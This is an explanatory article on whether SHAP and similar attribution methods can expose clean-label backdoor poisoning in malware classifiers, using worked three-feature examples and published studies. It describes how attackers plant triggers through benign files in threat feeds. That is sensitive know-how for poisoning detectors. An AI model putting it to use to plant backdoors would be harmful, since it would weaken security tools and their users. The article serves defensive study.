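# Can SHAP and similar attribution methods detect backdoors in malware classifiers?

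## What is a backdoor in a malware classifier, and what do SHAP values measure?

A malware classifier is a program that sorts files into malicious and benign. Most current classifiers are statistical models trained on a large number of files with known labels. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker causes the model to learn by adding altered files to the training data. The backdoored model classifies ordinary files correctly, but it labels malware as benign when the malware has a certain set of feature values, called the trigger.

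SHAP values divide a classifier's prediction for a single file among the file's features, giving each feature a number for how far it pushed the prediction towards "malware" or "benign". *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) used these values to choose triggers for a backdoor attack. A later defence called MDR (Make Data Reliable, 2022) uses them to look for poisoned files. Judging that defence requires knowing how files get into a training set and exactly what a SHAP value measures.

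### From uploaded file to trained model

A static classifier examines a file without running it, while a dynamic one runs the file in an isolated machine and records what it does. Anderson and Roth (2018) acknowledge in *EMBER* that static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no method can be right about every program, but they value it because it can stop a malicious file before it runs. Almost all the backdoor research discussed here concerns static classifiers.

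The training files come from threat feeds, services that collect files from their users and pass them on to security companies. On VirusTotal, a well-known threat feed, about 70 antivirus products scan each file that a user uploads. Companies depend on these feeds because they need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to Severi and colleagues. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes in-house programs, many versions of popular programs, and the output of many different compilers. A company may also add a smaller collection of files vetted by its own staff.

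Labels come from antivirus products' verdicts, but the rule varies. Anderson and Roth counted a file as benign if no vendor flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did, which they said made the dataset relatively easy. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) counted a file as malicious if at least five products without known business ties to one another detected it, and as benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the first upload. They discarded the files in between. The wait matters because antivirus products can miss malware at first. The same team collected 6,315 files that no product flagged initially but that enough products flagged later to count as malicious.

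Next, software turns each file into a row of numbers, called its features. For Windows programs, these include the file's size, summary information from its header, the outside functions it calls, statistics on its text strings, and how often each byte value occurs. Some of this information varies in length, since one program may call ten outside functions and another a thousand. Anderson and Roth handle this with feature hashing, which assigns each name to one of a fixed number of bins and uses the bins as features. A bin can therefore stand for many unrelated names. If an attribution method singles out such a feature, the analyst learns which bin mattered but still has to find out which name was in it.

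Finally, the engineers train a model on the rows and labels. They must retrain it repeatedly because malware changes and an old model gradually becomes less accurate. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes this retraining as an opportunity for attack because each round takes in new files from outside.

### Why the attacker leaves the labels alone

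In the usual threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do, the attacker can add files to the training data but cannot control their labels. This is because anyone can upload a file to a shared feed, but hardly any outsider can control how several dozen independent antivirus engines will label it.

The attacker's remaining option is clean-label poisoning. The attacker alters harmless programs so that they carry the trigger, then lets them enter the feeds. The programs are still harmless, so the engines correctly label them benign. A model trained on enough of them may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. Malware carrying the same feature values then has a good chance of being classified as benign. Checking labels doesn't help the defender, because the poisoned programs are labeled correctly.

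The threat model in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can either query a version of the model or train a surrogate, a stand-in model, to estimate which features matter. Knowing the feature set is a substantial requirement, but it is easier to meet for research datasets, whose feature definitions are public, than for a commercial product.

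In the clean-label setting, all the poisoned files are labelled benign, so the defender can skip the files labelled malicious, which make up half of the training set or more. The poison is still hard to find because benign software is very diverse and naturally contains odd-looking clusters of files. The 2024 paper also stresses that a defender may have no trustworthy reference set to compare against. Non-experts can be hired to check photographs, but confirming that a program hasn't been tampered with takes a specialist and a good deal of time.

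The assumption that attackers cannot influence labels does not always hold. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes attacks on Android malware detectors that mislead the antivirus engines supplying the labels. In its experiments, poisoning 1% of samples made several models useless, and changing 0.015% of the training data could flip the verdict on particular benign apps. These attacks produce wrong labels, so they are not clean-label attacks, and a defence built for clean-label poisoning may not catch them.

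### Backdoors, evasion and plain sabotage

Three other attacks on classifiers are easy to confuse with backdoors. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data untouched and modifies a malicious file to exploit a weakness the trained model already has. Availability poisoning alters the training data to make the model less accurate overall, which the owner is likely to notice. Targeted poisoning alters the data to make the model misjudge one particular file.

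To use a backdoor, an attacker must tamper with the training set and later with the malware. Severi and colleagues (2020) describe the ideal case by comparing the backdoored model with a model trained on clean data. The two agree on every ordinary file, but when malware contains the trigger, the clean model classifies it as malicious and the backdoored model classifies it as benign. The agreement on ordinary files makes backdoors hard to find, because the usual check on a new model is its accuracy on held-out files, which looks normal. Tampering twice takes extra effort, but the attacker can reuse one trigger in many different pieces of malware.

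The nearest case on record outside the laboratory is a 2020 incident that MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists as "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74 to 98 percent similar. The uploader had made them by running an existing ransomware file through a tool that rewrites program code. Most of the resulting variants would not run, but several vendors still classified them as that ransomware family.

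The incident confirms that an unknown outsider can use a shared feed to get a batch of manufactured files into vendors' training data. It was not a backdoor of the kind described here, since the files ended up labeled malicious and the entry mentions neither a trigger nor malware that later evaded detection. The entry also doesn't report any measurement of the files' effect on a vendor's model.

MITRE also lists attacks on commercial malware detectors, including an evasion attack on Cylance's product in 2019 and another by Kaspersky researchers on a Kaspersky model in 2021. Nobody has publicly documented a clean-label backdoor in a deployed malware classifier, so everything known about how well such backdoors work comes from experiments. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence that these backdoors aren't in use than it would be for most attacks, because a successful backdoor doesn't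 change the classifier's ordinary accuracy figures. But without a documented case, nobody can say how the triggers used in experiments compare with those a real attacker would use.

### The three data settings

Nearly all the experiments use one of three collections: EMBER, Contagio or Drebin. EMBER holds features of programs in the Portable Executable (PE) format, the standard format for Windows software. Its first version has 2,351 features per file, and its 2018 version has 2,381. Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024 from more than 3.2 million files of six types, with 2,568 features for each Windows file. Backdoor researchers have used the part with 64-bit Windows programs, called Win64. Contagio is a much smaller set of PDF documents. Drebin holds Android apps, each described by more than 545,000 yes/no features, nearly all of which are "no" for any given app.

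| Dataset | Labelled files | Features | Usual model | False positives, clean model | Missed malware, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, first version (Windows) | 600,000 training, 200,000 test | 2,351 | LightGBM | 1.12% | 1.67% |
| | | | EmberNN | 0.67% | 1.11% |
| EMBER 2018 (Windows) | 600,000 training, 200,000 test | 2,381 | LightGBM | – | – |
| EMBER2024, Win64 part | 520,000 training, 120,000 test | 2,568 | LightGBM | – | – |
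| Contagio (PDF) | 10,000 | 135 | Random forest | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| Drebin (Android) | 5,560 malicious, 123,453 benign | over 545,000 | Linear SVM | 0.26% | 7.6% |

Severi and colleagues measured the error rates in 2020 before any poisoning. LightGBM is a program for gradient-boosted decision trees. It builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. EmberNN is a four-layer neural network that Severi's team designed for EMBER. A random forest trains many decision trees independently and combines their votes. A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives each feature one fixed weight and adds up the weights of the features present.

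An attribution method that is exact for a linear model may be only approximate for a neural network, and a filter that works with 135 features may fail with half a million. The EMBER results carry the most weight because the dataset is large and several teams have worked on it.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it is used to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to model predictions under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In a malware classifier, the players are the features of one file, and the payout is the model's output for that file.

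Let $F$ be the set of all features and $S$ a subset of them. Write $v(S)$ for the output one would expect from the model if one knew only the features in $S$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket on the right is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ joins the features already known. That change can depend heavily on which features are already known, so the sum runs over every subset $S$ that leaves $i$ out. The fraction weights each change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the file's features are revealed one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is thus the average effect of revealing feature $i$ over all possible orders.

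Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 1 when neither is known, 0 when only A is known, 1 when only B is known, and −3 when both are known. If A is revealed first, it lowers the output by 1, and B then lowers it by 3. If B is revealed first, it changes nothing, and A then lowers the output by 4. Averaging over the two orders gives A an attribution of −2.5 and B an attribution of −1.5. B has no effect on its own, but it still receives a sizeable share because the output depends on the combination. Backdoor triggers are also combinations of features, so the way SHAP divides a joint effect matters for detecting them.

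The two attributions add up to −4, exactly the distance from the starting output of 1 to the final −3. This is the additivity property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for file $x$, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the output expected before any feature is known. For malware classifiers, the output is usually on the log-odds scale, where 0 means even odds, positive numbers mean "malware" and negative numbers mean "benign". An output of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of malware, and −3 to about 5%. Positive SHAP values push the output towards "malware" and negative ones push it towards "benign".

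Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with local accuracy and two further properties. The first is that a feature missing from the input gets zero, and the second is that a feature's attribution cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. The theorem is a reason to prefer Shapley values to ad hoc scores, but it does not imply that a feature with a large attribution is suspicious. Many features have large negative values in clean models because they are typical of harmless software.

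### Background data

A classifier trained on 2,351 features needs a value for every feature, so computing $v(S)$ requires filling in the features outside $S$. In practice, the analyst chooses a set of background files, copies the missing values from them, and averages the model's outputs. The base value $\phi_0$ is then the average output over the background files.

A SHAP value is always relative to a comparison group, called the background. This is clearest in a linear model, where the formula reduces to $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, the feature's weight times the difference between its value in this file and its average in the background. Suppose a file has a yes/no feature with weight −2. If 90% of the background files also have the feature, its attribution is −0.2. If only half of them do, its attribution is −1, five times as large, even though the model and file are the same. A study that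 compares SHAP values across files or models therefore needs to hold the background fixed.

Copying values from other files also treats the features as independent, but file features often depend on each other. For example, a program's total size cannot be smaller than the size of the code inside it. Mixing values from two files can create a combination that no real file could have, and the model's output for that combination is an extrapolation beyond its training data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional expectations, which would respect these dependencies, and introduce independence as an optional simplification to make the computation manageable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the most general version of SHAP makes this simplification by default.

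### Fast and slow versions

Computing the formula directly is infeasible with 2,351 features, because the number of subsets for a single attribution has 708 digits. Exact computation of Shapley values is also NP-hard in general, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes. Every practical method therefore either estimates the values or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

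KernelSHAP estimates them, and needs nothing except the ability to query the model. It picks subsets of features, fills in the rest from the background, and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model to the results, with one coefficient per feature, and reads off the coefficients as attributions. In the fit, a subset of $s$ out of $d$ features has the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

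The weight is largest for subsets that contain almost no features or almost all of them. It is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the attributions to add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exactly the Shapley values when it uses this weighting and includes every subset.

Estimating SHAP values this way takes a lot of computing time. An analyst who tries 2,000 subsets against 100 background files needs 200,000 model evaluations to explain one file, and a training set may hold hundreds of thousands of files. Severi and colleagues used KernelSHAP for one experiment in 2020 and noted that it took significant computation.

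An analyst with access to the model can do much better by using a variant of SHAP suited to its type. TreeSHAP works directly through the branches of decision trees and suits LightGBM and random forests. Neural networks have two approximate methods. DeepSHAP computes attributions for small components of the network and passes them backwards from the output to the input, while GradientSHAP averages the network's gradients at points between background files and the file being explained. Linear models need only the short formula above. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) matches variants to model types in much the same way and still finds the approach very time-consuming.

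A company that checks its own training data owns the model, so it can normally use the fast variants of SHAP. If it computes SHAP values on a surrogate model instead, the values describe the surrogate and may not apply to the deployed model.

LIME, an older method, also fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs around one input and uses the coefficients as attributions. It weights the samples in that fit by a rule of thumb, so its attributions may not be Shapley values or add up to the prediction. KernelSHAP is in effect the same regression with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to produce Shapley values.

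### How studies keep score

Attack success rate is the share of triggered malware that the backdoored model classifies as benign, counting only malware that a clean model detects. This restriction keeps ordinary misses from inflating the figure. Some studies instead report the backdoored model's accuracy on triggered malware, which is 100% minus the attack success rate, so an accuracy of 30% means an attack success rate of 70%.

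Papers report the poison rate as a share of either the whole training set or the benign class, so rates from different studies may not be directly comparable. In a training set of 600,000 files, half of them benign, 6,000 poisoned files make up 1% of the whole set but 2% of the benign class.

The basic measure for defences that clean the training set before the final training run is poison recall, the share of poisoned samples that the defence removes. In the example, a recall of 90% leaves 600 poisoned files in place, and whether those are enough for the backdoor to work depends on the trigger and the model. Evaluating the defence therefore also requires retraining on the cleaned data and measuring the attack success rate again.

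Poison recall doesn't account for the clean files that a defence discards along with the poison, so a defence could reach 100% by deleting every benign file. A count of these false removals is therefore also needed. If the filter in the example discards 15,000 clean files, it removes about 5% of the clean benign class. The loss may be harmless if those files resemble thousands of others, but it is more worrying if they are unusual programs, which anomaly filters tend to pick. A model that has never seen such programs may later classify them as malware.

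Vendors care a great deal about that last error, because a false positive can block a customer's legitimate software and somebody then has to investigate. Severi and colleagues (2024) call such errors particularly expensive for security vendors. Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. On a computer with 100,000 harmless files, a rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms and a rate of 0.1% means 100.

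Many detection tasks require a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to Joyce and colleagues, whose own baseline model catches 94.48% of malware at a rate of 1%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) cites figures from the makers of the original EMBER model, which caught more than 92.99% of malware at a rate under 0.1%. The LightGBM model in the 2020 backdoor experiments had a rate of 1.12%, more than ten times that limit, before any poisoning or filtering. A defence that adds a few tenths of a percentage point would barely show in such an experiment but could be unacceptable in a product.

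## When does a trigger show up in SHAP values, and when does it stay hidden?

A SHAP value describes one file relative to a background. An analyst looking for a backdoor therefore has to choose which files to explain and which background to use, usually without knowing the trigger. A made-up model with three features shows how much the results depend on those two choices.

### A backdoored model with three features

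Each feature is either present or absent. Feature A is common in malware, and t1 and t2 together form the trigger. The model outputs 0.9 ("malware") if A is present, unless t1 and t2 are both present too. Otherwise it outputs 0.1 ("benign"). The outputs are probabilities instead of log-odds to keep the arithmetic simple. A single background file, the baseline, supplies the value of every feature not yet revealed. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls this the fixed-baseline form of the Shapley value and notes that it needs only one model evaluation per subset of features.

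The model outputs 0.1 both for malware that carries the trigger and for the baseline, a file in which all three features are absent. The attributions must therefore add up to zero, but each can still be large. Three features can be revealed in six orders. In the two orders where A comes last, the trigger is already complete and the output stays at 0.1. In the other four, revealing A raises the output by 0.8, and revealing the last feature, t1 or t2, lowers it by 0.8. A therefore gets four sixths of 0.8, or +0.533. Each trigger feature causes the fall in two of the six orders, so t1 and t2 get −0.267 each.

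The table gives this result along with those for other files and another baseline.

| File explained | Baseline | A | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware with the trigger | All three absent | +0.533 | −0.267 | −0.267 |
| Malware without the trigger | All three absent | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned benign file | All three absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned benign file | Malware with A only | −0.533 | −0.133 | −0.133 |
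| Ordinary benign file | Malware with A only | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware with the trigger | Malware with A only | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Malware without the trigger has the same values for t1 and t2 as the baseline, so revealing them doesn't change the model's output, and A gets the whole +0.8. An analyst could explain every such sample in a collection without learning that t1 and t2 matter.

Defenders most need to recognise the poisoned benign file, because it is the kind that sits in the training set. It has t1 and t2 but not A. Against the all-absent baseline, the output stays at 0.1 whichever features are revealed, so all three attributions are zero. Against a baseline of malware with A, the output starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.1 when either A is revealed to be absent or the trigger is completed. The feature whose reveal causes the drop gets the full −0.8 for that order. A is revealed before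 the trigger is complete in four of the six orders, so its average attribution is −0.533, which leaves −0.133 each for t1 and t2. An ordinary benign file gets −0.8 for A and zero for t1 and t2, so this baseline, unlike the all-absent one, distinguishes the poisoned file from ordinary benign files.

Attributions thus reveal a trigger only in files that carry it, and only against a background that gives the trigger something to overturn.

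The example is an extreme case, because its trigger has no effect on a file that already looks benign. In a linear model, such as the SVM commonly used on Drebin, a trigger feature gets the same attribution in a poisoned benign app as in triggered malware, because the app's other features don't affect it. Boosted trees and neural networks can behave either way, so how strongly the trigger shows in poisoned training files has to be measured for each model and attack.

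An experiment with photographs shows the same blind spot. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an image classifier that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights the influential regions of an image, mostly highlighted the sheep in one such picture. It could not highlight the patch, because the patch wasn't there. The paper concludes that finding this kind of fault requires tracing predictions back to the training data.

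### Choosing the background

A mixed background brings the trigger's SHAP values closer to zero. If half the background files in the example were malware with A and half had none of the three features, t1 and t2 would each get −0.067 in the poisoned benign file, half of what they get against malware alone.

Several recent papers document how much the choice of background data can change an explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background samples can explain the same prediction differently. *VARSHAP* (2025) kept one data point fixed and changed data far away from it, and the attribution of one feature at that point went from positive to negative. The sign also flipped when the explained function was the known true rule instead of a trained network, which suggests that SHAP's dependence on the wider data caused the change.

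*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a similar result for integrated gradients, a method that adds up a neural network's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Changing the baseline from zeros to average values can flip the sign of most features' attributions. The paper doesn't treat this as a defect, since each baseline gives a different comparison. It criticizes researchers only for leaving the baseline unstated or presenting the result as the one true attribution.

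In the three-feature model, comparing a poisoned file with typical malware reveals the trigger, but comparing it with an empty file does not, because the model gives the poisoned and empty files the same output. The analyst has to choose the baseline, since there is no default to rely on. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and a row of zeros in EMBER would describe a program with no bytes.

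*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem with real Android apps. Its SHAP runs set randomly chosen features to zero, which amounts to an all-absent baseline. For one benign app from Drebin, SHAP returned zero for every feature. Malicious verdicts depended on a few features and benign ones on many, so removing features seldom turned a benign app into a malicious one, and SHAP had no change to explain. An explanation was sometimes possible when as few as 5% of the altered copies changed class, but only 31% of the benign apps reached that threshold. Clean-label poison is always in the benign class, so a defender who used this set-up would get the emptiest explanations for the class that contains the poison.

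### Faults that SHAP has found in malware data

SHAP has been better at revealing faults that affect much of a dataset. Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues used TreeSHAP to check two collections of Windows event logs, which record what a program does as it runs (*Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*). They trained a random forest on how often each type of event occurred.

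The first dataset came from 700 malicious and 699 benign programs, and the model classified the test files with 100% accuracy. When the team looked at explanations of individual predictions, they found that the benign files had a count of zero for every event involving files or the Windows registry. Real programs open files all the time, but the logging tool had produced events faster than the system could save them, so new entries had overwritten old ones. After the team changed its logging method and recorded the benign programs again, the model reached 99.6% accuracy using 11 of the 71 features.

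The second collection held logs from 148 benign and 148 malicious scripts, and the classifier again reached 100% accuracy at first. The four file operations that SHAP ranked highest were all consistently frequent in benign logs and rare in malicious ones. One of them averaged 78.9 occurrences per benign log and 1.5 per malicious log. The team suspected that the recording environment caused the difference, and when they recorded both classes in the same environment, the averages were 4.4 and 6.4. They then collected the data again on several machines, and accuracy fell to 85%. The original model had largely learned to tell the environments apart.

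Gwak and colleagues also examined scripts labelled malicious that the model had classified as benign. One was a single line that cleared the system's event logs, which either an attacker or an administrator might do. Every important feature in that script pushed the prediction towards "benign". Another script labelled malicious only printed a sentence on the screen. The team removed such cases from the training data.

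SHAP succeeded in these cases on malware data, but a backdoor would offer fewer of the clues that led to those successes. The missing logs affected benign files as a class, and the perfect accuracy was suspicious, whereas a backdoor affects a small share of files and doesn't change accuracy on ordinary ones. The search for wrong labels began with the model's mistakes, but clean-label poison is correctly labeled, and the backdoored model will normally predict those labels.

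The ranking step also favours widespread faults, because Gwak and colleagues ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value over the dataset. Suppose the three-feature model's training set is half malware and half benign files, 1% of all files are poisoned, and the baseline is malware with A. The average would be about 0.4 for A and 0.0013 for each trigger feature, about 300 times smaller. The trigger would rank far down the list even though it fully controls the verdict on any malware that carries it.

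Another difficulty is that clean models also rely on strange features. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained Windows malware classifiers on sets of 8,792 files, varying how many of the benign files were packed. Packed files are compressed or encrypted to disguise or protect their contents. They used TRUSTEE, a tool that approximates a model with a small decision tree, and then looked up the most important features in the files. Between 85% and 90% of those features were unrelated to malicious behaviour.

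When all the benign files were unpacked and all the malware was packed, the leading feature in four of five runs was a four-letter string. The string was an ordinary instruction sequence left by a particular compiler, and packing had hidden it in most of the malware. When the training set included packed benign files, the models relied mainly on fragments of digital certificates. XGBoost, a second type of classifier, relied on the same kinds of features.

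In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues found that several benign Android apps were classified as benign because of a combination of touchscreen support, a launcher entry and internet permission, which is also frequent in malicious apps. It is therefore quite normal for a meaningless feature to push files towards "benign". An analyst needs further evidence to call such a feature a trigger, such as where the files carrying it came from or how the model classifies malware that contains it.

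### Signals the analyst does not suspect

Gwak's team could recognise a fault because they knew how their logs should look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used image classifiers to test whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The researchers planted three of them (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

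A model counted as spurious if adding the signal to images of other classes switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. This switch rate closely resembles a backdoor's attack success rate. The researchers then compared explanations from the two groups, using four attribution methods based on the network's gradients.

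When the images contained the tag, the methods highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. The methods had trouble with the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there. They also raised false alarms, as maps from normal models that ignored the tag still scored 0.41 to 0.81 against the ideal tag map. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

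On images without the tag, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for spurious and normal models, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the methods could not conclusively detect an unknown signal, because the maps don't show what caused the difference.

In a user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among those who hadn't been told about possible spurious signals, the median rating for a model that relied on such signals was 4 without explanations and 3 with attribution maps, which was still too high to count as rejection. Among those who had been told, the median with attribution maps was also 3. Only participants who had been told and also used a method that tests for named concepts rejected the model,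 with a median rating of 2.

The paper recommends testing for a suspected signal by computing attributions on inputs that contain it, for the class it is tied to. This is the same condition as in the three-feature model. The experiments covered only neural networks for images and did not include SHAP, so the scores are weak evidence of how TreeSHAP would do on EMBER. The reasoning about inputs without the signal still applies, because it doesn't depend on the type of data.

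Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), arguing that explanations may contain evidence that people cannot see. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple images. They then trained a classifier on attribution maps from 70 models of each kind to identify which kind had produced a map, and tested it on the other 30 of each. It was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

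The breakdown by type of image matters more for backdoors. Accuracy was 87% to 96% on images that contained the artefact and belonged to the class it was tied to, which correspond to poisoned benign files. It was only 59% to 69% on images of other classes without the artefact, which correspond to ordinary malware. It was 84% to 90% on images of the tied class without the artefact, but that result may not carry over to a backdoored dataset, where nearly all benign files lack the trigger and the model can use many other features to classify them as benign.

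Cardozo's result is strong evidence that attributions contain some useful information about unknown signals. Defenders can't use the method yet, though, because the classifier learned from dozens of models with the same artefact it was later tested on. A security company has a single suspect model and no examples of the attacker's trigger.

More recent work has moved away from having people inspect explanations one at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a 2019 method that clusters the attribution maps of many samples to reveal separate strategies within one model. Poisoned files might form their own cluster, provided their attributions include the trigger. The study also notes that a model with a shortcut tends to keep high test accuracy because the test data usually have the same flaw as the training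 data.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by importance over a whole dataset, compares the rankings from three models, and tests the differences statistically. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) reverses the usual order by first searching the training data for attributes that occur with a label more often than they should. It then tests whether the model relies on them, since a model may use only some of these correlations.

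For a malware classifier, that last step would mean setting the suspected feature values on known malware and checking whether the verdict changes. In the three-feature model, setting t1 and t2 together would lower the output from 0.9 to 0.1, while setting either alone would not change it. This test provides much stronger evidence than an attribution, but the analyst still needs a short list of combinations to try, which attributions could help produce.

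### Do explanation methods agree?

If several attribution methods picked out the same features, an analyst could trust each one more. Warnecke and colleagues compared six methods on four neural networks for security tasks, including detectors for Android malware and malicious PDF files. They counted how many of the ten most important features each pair of methods shared, or of the top fifty for one system with very long inputs. The lists differed considerably, and for a system that looks for source code vulnerabilities, every method chose a different top ten.

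When Warnecke and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same files, on average only 26% of the top ten features matched between runs for Android apps, and 41% for PDF files. The results varied because this version of SHAP uses random samples. The methods that compute attributions from the network's parameters gave identical results every time, and Warnecke and colleagues recommended two of them, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. *SoK* (2022) also found integrated gradients effective in three security applications, but found the explanations hard for practitioners to act on. Explanations can also be manipulated, and Warnecke and colleagues considered none of the six methods robust against manipulation.

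Agreement was still low in 2026. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) compared 66 pairs of configurations on each of four network traffic datasets. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.256 to 0.309 across the datasets. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models as well as the methods. But when they compared LIME and SHAP on the same neural network, on one dataset, the correlation was −0.137, slightly less agreement than chance would produce.

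In the study, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method for neural networks, had correlations above 0.91 on three of the datasets when both used the same rule for choosing a reference input. El-Mahmoud and colleagues partly attribute this agreement to the shared reference. Agreement between methods that share a reference is therefore weak confirmation, because both would miss a trigger that the reference hides.

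Repeatable explanations can also mislead. In six of twelve settings, standard LIME chose the same top features on every run. The team then changed how LIME sampled and corrected samples that broke the rules of network protocols, and the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. The earlier consistency had depended on how LIME built its samples. In the same study, SHAP's results were identical from run to run. The instability Warnecke's team saw therefore comes from random sampling and need not affect an analyst who uses TreeSHAP with a fixed background, though even stable results can fail to answer the analyst's question.

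### Shared credit and unreadable features

A trigger may have a large total effect while each of its features gets only a small attribution. If the trigger in the three-feature model had eight features instead of two, each would get −0.089 in triggered malware against the all-absent baseline, and together they would get −0.711. An analyst reading a list of single features could easily miss them, so it helps to add up the attributions of features that tend to occur together.

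Correlated features cause a related problem. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) studied it on EMBER and BODMAS, another collection of Windows files. They distinguish two versions of SHAP. Interventional SHAP, the usual version, copies missing values from background files. Conditional SHAP uses only values that are likely given the known features.

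Conditional SHAP can credit features that the model ignores. Suppose the output $g(B)$ depends only on feature $B$, and an unused feature $R$ is correlated with $B$. For a file where $R$ has the value $r$, the attribution of $R$ is

$$\phi_R=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E[g(B)\mid R=r]-E[g(B)]\bigr).$$

$R$ comes before $B$ in half of the orders, and knowing $R$ then changes the expected value of $B$ and therefore the expected output. In the other half, $B$ is already known and $R$ adds nothing. The sign of $R$'s SHAP value depends entirely on how $R$ and $B$ are associated in the data, so it can flip between datasets even if the model stays the same. If $m$ features all carry exactly the same information, each gets $1/m$ of the credit, however many of them the model uses.

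Mohseni and colleagues tested this on EMBER's 2018 data by adding exact copies of existing features. When they copied 20 features once each, the originals lost 49.5% of their attribution in a LightGBM model, very close to the predicted half, and accuracy did not change. With XGBoost the average loss was 37.9%, but the results were erratic, and some groups of features lost more than 80%. Mohseni and colleagues attribute this to how XGBoost chooses between identical columns when it builds its trees. Some of the shift may therefore come from the trees actually using the copies rather than from a flaw in SHAP.

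For a backdoor search, interventional SHAP has the advantage of always giving zero to features the model ignores. Conditional SHAP might give nonzero values to such features if they accompany the trigger in the poisoned files. The drawback of interventional SHAP is that it tests the model on unrealistic mixtures of files. Such mixtures are likely to be common in EMBER's 2018 version, where Mohseni and colleagues found strong links between the byte, entropy and text features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that a Shapley value means little unless the researcher states which version produced it, because for correlated features the two can differ by any factor.

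Even a correct attribution may not tell an analyst what to look at. Mohammed and Zhang could trace the string in their first dataset to a compiler because the feature's name was the string itself. In one run on EMBER, the dominant feature was "byteentropy_77", one cell in a table of statistics about how random the file's bytes are. It corresponds to no particular part of the file, and they identified only its general category. Hashed features are even harder to interpret because each bin combines unrelated names. An analyst can still collect and examine all files with the same unusual values, but cannot judge from the feature alone whether it makes sense.

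### Surrogates and computing time

An outside auditor who can query a model but not see its parameters can train a surrogate on the model's answers, then explain the surrogate with a faster method. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with three surrogates of different sizes. About 70% of the top ten features matched those of the original model for the Android model, and about 55% matched for the PDF model. This agreement was higher than that between query-only methods and methods that use the model's parameters, but a good part of the explanation was still wrong.

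A surrogate can copy only the behaviour that its training queries reveal, so it may miss the backdoor. If none of the queried files contained both t1 and t2, a surrogate of the three-feature model would learn only that A means malware. Its attributions for t1 and t2 would then be zero in every file, including triggered malware. A defender can do better by training the surrogate on the suspect training set, which contains the poisoned files. Even then, the surrogate may learn the trigger more weakly or more strongly than the deployed model does.

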